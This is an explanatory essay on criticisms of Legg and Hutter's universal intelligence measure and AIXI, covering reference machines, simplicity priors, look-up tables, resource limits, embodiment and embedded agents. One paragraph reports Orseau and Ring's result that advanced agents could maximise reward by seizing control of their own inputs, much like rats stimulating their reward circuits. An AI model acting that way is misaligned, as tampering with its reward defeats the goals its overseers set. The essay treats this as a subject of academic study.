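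But symmetry does not determine which agent scores higher. In an invented example, one environment gives a reward of 1 in the first step, then 1 forever if the agent goes left and 0 forever if it goes right. Its mirror image gives 0 in the first step, then 0 forever for left and 1 forever for right. An agent that goes left after a 1 and right after a 0 gets the highest possible reward in both, while an agent with the opposite rule gets the lowest. Exchanging left and right gives another symmetric pair, in which the second agent wins. A symmetric machine can give almost all the weight to either pair, so either agent can score higher.

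A more radical repair would drop the weights and call an agent optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property, Pareto optimality, does not depend on the choice of machine, and AIXI has it. But Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy has it too, because for any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second when their actions first differ.

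Genewein and colleagues allow the score to be limited to tasks of human interest, which would remove many strange environments, including most of the traps above. Someone would still have to choose the weights, such as how much chess should count relative to cooking, but people could at least argue about that choice in terms of what they value.

### Why should simple environments count more?

Even if there were a natural choice of machine, the definition's preference for simplicity would still be open to question. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler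 environments are more likely to be real. They argue that scientists find simplicity and complexity together, as when elementary particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies.

Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the machine is fixed, so the complaint about vagueness applies to Legg and Hutter only through the choice of machine. Dominitz and Manski also ask why scientists should pick a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence, but AIXI does not pick just one.

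Their doubt about whether simpler environments are more likely is harder to answer. If Occam's razor does not lead to better predictions, a measure of intelligence has no reason to reward its use. A partial defence is that weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero along an infinite list of environments. But this does not require the weight to halve with each extra bit of complexity, or determine which environments get the most weight.

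Hibbard adds that Occam's razor favours short answers, but the programs in the definition serve as questions, and a longer program is arguably a harder question that should count for more. He proposes a finite alternative, with environments written in an ordinary numerical programming language and limited to a minimum and maximum length. The minimum stops a few tiny programs from dominating, and the maximum makes it possible to give complex environments more weight than simple ones. The numerical operations would make the environments more like the physical world. Hibbard recognises that this brings human experience back into the measure.

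### Language models as reference machines

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) bases the choice of computer on human experience. He revives the C-test, the 1998 test of letter sequences that he co-designed, but replaces its minimal computer with a large language model. A program is now a description in ordinary language, such as "the kings and queens of England", which the model carries out. Its length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to the wording, so a phrase with a probability of 1/1024 counts as 10 bits. Running time adds to the total, as in the original C-test, but is now counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The total also takes into account the part of the sequence already shown. If the model can continue a sequence unaided, the program is empty and only the running time counts.

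The original rule against sequences with rival explanations still applies. It excludes a, b, b, c, c, because "the nth letter n times" continues with c and "one a, then each letter twice" continues with d. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that this rule makes the C-test less sensitive to the choice of machine.

Hernández-Orallo used three small language models as reference machines (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning) and gave the test to twelve others. The rankings were almost identical across the three machines, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. The number of bits required for individual sequences varied far more between machines. One sequence required 12 bits on Qwen3-14B and 103 on Phi-4-reasoning. If these bit counts set the weights in a Legg–Hutter score, that gap would change the sequence's weight by a factor of about 2^91.

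Hernández-Orallo also checked whether a reference machine has an advantage on its own test. On 28 sequences that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning could handle, each model's own costs predicted its successes better than the other model's costs did. The difference was clear for Qwen3-14B and small for Phi-4-reasoning. He considers the size of the effect uncertain because it rests on two comparisons, and he excludes reference machines from the rankings on their own tests.

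Earlier proposals called for a reference machine with as few built-in assumptions as possible, whereas Hernández-Orallo chooses one because it contains a great deal of human knowledge. He acknowledges the resulting bias towards English and Western culture, and suggests using other models for other cultures. The agreement between his three machines is encouraging, but two of them belong to the same family and all three were trained on human text. It is evidence that similar machines give similar rankings, but it doesn't show that the rankings are independent of the machine.

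He has not built a reference machine for the Legg–Hutter score either. His test uses complexity to measure how difficult a sequence is, not to set its weight in the score, and the test-taker never acts on an environment. He suggests small games as a next step. For these, he would measure the complexity of a good solution instead of the complexity of the game, because he thinks simple, uninteresting environments dominate Legg and Hutter's measure.

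## Does the definition leave out the agent's body, resources and inner workings?

Other critics object that the formula represents an agent only by π, the rule that links what it observes to what it does.

### Look-up tables and the Chinese room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. The machine contains only an enormous table of questions and answers. Legg and Hutter found it worrying that a finite machine could pass the test, seemingly without real intelligence. They conceded that the same challenge applies to their own measure, as it does to any test based on external behaviour.

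The table would be extremely large. If an environment can send just four signals in each cycle, there are about a trillion possible sequences after 20 cycles. But a finite table could match a good agent's score almost exactly. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, so the reward still to come after n cycles shrinks towards zero as n grows. A table that copies the agent's first n actions therefore loses very little reward if n is large enough. It would also appear to learn from experience, because each entry corresponds to a whole history.

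Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. An agent with a high score can solve a huge range of problems either way.

Legg and Hutter give a similar answer to John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for handling the characters, so well that the answers seem to come from a fluent speaker. Legg and Hutter say that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance. If it does in some well-defined situation, they argue, the score already reflects it, because the score covers all such situations. If understanding has no measurable effect, they are not sure how anyone would define it. They take the same view of consciousness, emotion and free will.

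These replies follow from Legg and Hutter's stated goal of building powerful and flexible machines. They will not satisfy someone who thinks intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers. R. R. Gudwin, one of the researchers whose definitions they collected, wanted to examine a system's architecture and processes as well as its behaviour. In Block's example, whoever filled in the table did the reasoning in advance, and many people would say the intelligence was theirs. Legg and Hutter have a good case that a high score is worth having, but that does not settle what "intelligence" means.

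### Limited resources

Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly defined it as making the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter call including such limits in the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computing power is unavoidable, every real agent has to cope with it anyway, so the definition need not mention it. If it is avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

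They add that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. A rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They still consider efficiency an important goal for AI research, and their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from little data.

The "superfluous" part of this reply is weak, because a time limit in the definition would distinguish a fast computer from a slow one running the same program. Every real agent has limited time, but the formula ignores speed, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe objected.

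Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, make the related point that a real agent built to AIXI's design would compute forever and never act. They describe an alternative called bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1995. Russell compared only the programs that can run on a given machine. In each cycle, the program runs for a fixed time, such as 0.01 seconds, and if it has not chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default one. The best program is the one with the best average results across a set of environments.

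Orseau and Ring combine this with the Legg–Hutter score by giving every agent a fixed number of computing steps per cycle and a fixed amount of memory for its code and data. No program can calculate which agent is best under these limits, but the best agent, unlike AIXI, is itself a program that could run.

### Where should the reward come from?

Legg and Hutter had the environment supply the reward so that the same agent could face many different goals. In 2007 they conceded that this is not quite accurate. If the environment is the whole universe, it does not define a reward for a particular agent. A person who touches something hot feels pain because of how the body interprets the event, which suggests that reward belongs inside the agent.

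But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever. Legg and Hutter compare this to taking drugs. They say a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. The cap on total reward would then be a rule of the goal system instead of an implausible restriction on the universe. They kept the two-part version because it was enough for their purposes.

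Putting the reward outside the agent does not prevent the agent from taking control of it. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the interviewer recalls that Orseau and Ring showed in 2011 that some kinds of advanced agents would maximise reward by seizing control of their own inputs, much as rats do when scientists let them stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. This would count as success under the Legg–Hutter score, which counts only the rewards the agent receives. A separate goal system could avoid the problem if it judged the state of the world and the agent could not tamper with that system.

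### Bodies and senses

One objection is that an agent's particular senses and limbs shape its intelligence, so a measure that ignores them misses something essential. Legg and Hutter reply that their framework allows any sensors and actuators, because all information passes through very general channels. For example, observations can come from a camera, a nose or a keyboard.

The definition can accommodate any body as long as the agent is the whole system, body included, but it gives no score to a brain on its own. Legg and Hutter note in their survey of animal testing that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. Someone testing a rat would have to decide whether to present each observation as a smell or, say, a flash of light, and the same rat could do better with smells. The formula would treat the rat tested with smells and the rat tested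 with light as two agents with separate scores.

Michael Timothy Bennett, in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), raises a similar problem for software, because a program's score depends on what interprets it. For example, two processors could read the same file as different instructions, so that one robot turns left where another turns right. The choice of reference machine is a separate issue, since it affects how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter could answer that they score the behaviour of the program and the processor together. But their formula does not represent the processor as a physical object.

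### Agents that the world can damage

A real agent is part of the world it acts in, and the world can damage it, reprogram it or slow it down. Suppose two robots run the same program, but one has its processor in a sealed case and the other's is exposed. When it rains, water gets into the exposed processor and that robot starts to behave erratically.

The formula cannot express the difference between the two robots. If π stands for the program, both get the same score. If π stands for the robot's actual behaviour, no single rule describes the exposed robot, because its next action depends on rain that its sensors may never have reported. A tester could write an environment in which rain makes all later actions useless, but this would penalise both robots equally, because the environment receives only the agent's actions and cannot take its case into account.

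AIXI has the same limitation. Orseau and Ring point out that it cannot predict, even in principle, that humans will update its code or give it new sensors. They warn that an agent may tend towards highly risky behaviour if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or computer.

The mathematics also prevents AIXI from giving any weight to a world that contains AIXI, including its own. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can calculate, or at least approximate from below. An environment that contained AIXI would have to work out AIXI's actions, which no such program can do. For the same reason, AIXI cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list both problems among the theory's shortcomings.

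### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring set out to replace the score, in two steps, with one for embedded agents, which are part of their environment. In the first step, the environment stores the agent's code and memory. After each cycle the agent proposes a new version of itself, and the environment determines the next version. It may keep the proposed version, change it or destroy the agent. Separate channels for actions and observations are no longer necessary, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly.

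At this stage a separate computer with unlimited power still runs the agent. In the second step the environment does this too, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the world provides. The designers choose the agent's initial state, π₁, and the laws of the world determine everything that follows. Written out as a sum, the value of that choice is

V(π₁) = expected value of (γ₂u₂ + γ₃u₃ + γ₄u₄ + …)

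Here u is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the history is at each step, and the weights γ determine how much each step counts. A probability distribution ρ describes how the world develops from the initial state, and the expected value is taken over ρ.

The formula differs from Legg and Hutter's in three main ways. The environment no longer provides a reward, since u scores the course of events from outside, much like the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter had suggested. The symbol π₁ stands for a string of bits placed in the world rather than a rule that the agent follows forever. The weighted sum over environments is replaced by ρ, which can be a universal mixture like the one AIXI uses, preferably biased by what people know about the real world.

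Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. At each step u is 1 if the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest. The agent may need to detect and avoid gliders to survive. It has no special status on the grid, and after the first step the boundary between it and its surroundings may blur or disappear.

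This measure can distinguish the sealed robot from the exposed one, and it makes inner workings matter again. Orseau and Ring limit the length of π₁ because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long, and this limit would exclude Block's gigantic table. Environments can also read an agent's code, so for every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment could punish one of two agents that behave identically, unlike the traps that Leike and Hutter later built, which respond to what an agent does.

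The new measure requires more choices than the old one. Someone has to choose u, the weights γ and the maximum length, as well as a reference machine if ρ is a universal mixture. Orseau and Ring admit that people have very little insight into ρ, the universe they live in. They present their formula as a more realistic target for AI research and do not use it to rank actual agents.

Agents can also have difficulty reasoning about themselves as part of the world. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, whose work is described in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), considered Orseau and Ring's approach a better fit for the real world than the traditional framework. But in a model based on formal logic, they found that a naive agent could reason incorrectly about its future versions and put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring's formula avoids this problem by valuing each agent from outside. The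 best agent may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works best in its environment.

### Universes that contain the agent

Genewein and colleagues, who include Orseau, write that AIXI cannot model itself as part of the world or take other AIXIs into account, but that recent work has addressed both problems. They are referring to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, who include Hutter.

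AIXI tries to work out which environment it is in, whereas the agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe try to work out which universe they are in. A universe here is a single process that produces both the agent's actions and the world's responses. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and revises its beliefs after each. Its own actions can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world.

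Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose two players each earn 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so under classical game theory a rational player defects. Now suppose an embedded agent is 90% sure that it faces a copy, and otherwise expects its opponent to choose by tossing a coin. If it cooperates, its copy will too, so it expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. If it defects, it expects 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, so it cooperates.

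It is harder to ensure that the agent's own universe is among those it considers. Bayesian predictions approach the truth if the agent gave the true universe some positive weight at the start. But an ideal agent that considers only universes a program can approximate from below cannot itself be approximated this way, so, like AIXI, it leaves out the universe that contains it.

Meulemans and colleagues solve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Fallenstein and colleagues invented one version, the reflective oracle, in 2015. It answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a program's probability of printing 1 exceeds some number p.

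This seems to allow a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A fixed answer of yes or no would be false. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and at that value the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

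Meulemans and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class that contains every computable universe and universes containing their ideal agents. These agents can therefore learn to predict one another and themselves. This deals with the problem of other AIXIs. Earlier researchers had already used reflective oracles to solve that problem for agents that stand outside their environment.

The embedding problem is only partly solved. Meulemans and colleagues say that their requirements for a theory of embedded agents do not cover changes that an agent or its environment makes to the agent's policy. The requirements therefore leave out cases such as rain getting into a robot's processor. Their ideal agents also depend on an incomputable oracle, so they do not face the time and memory limits that Orseau and Ring wanted to include.

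The problem of dogmatic priors may be worse for an embedded agent, because it can take a departure from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response.

Their work repairs the theory of the ideal agent but doesn't repair the score. They assign values to universes, but each universe already contains its agent, and replacing the agent produces a different universe. Scoring a dog or a chess program would need a rule for placing it in each universe and a way of weighting the results. Orseau and Ring's formula has a placement rule, because the designers put π₁ into the world at the start. Genewein and colleagues still use the 2007 version when they define the score in 2026, and in that version the agent is outside every environment.
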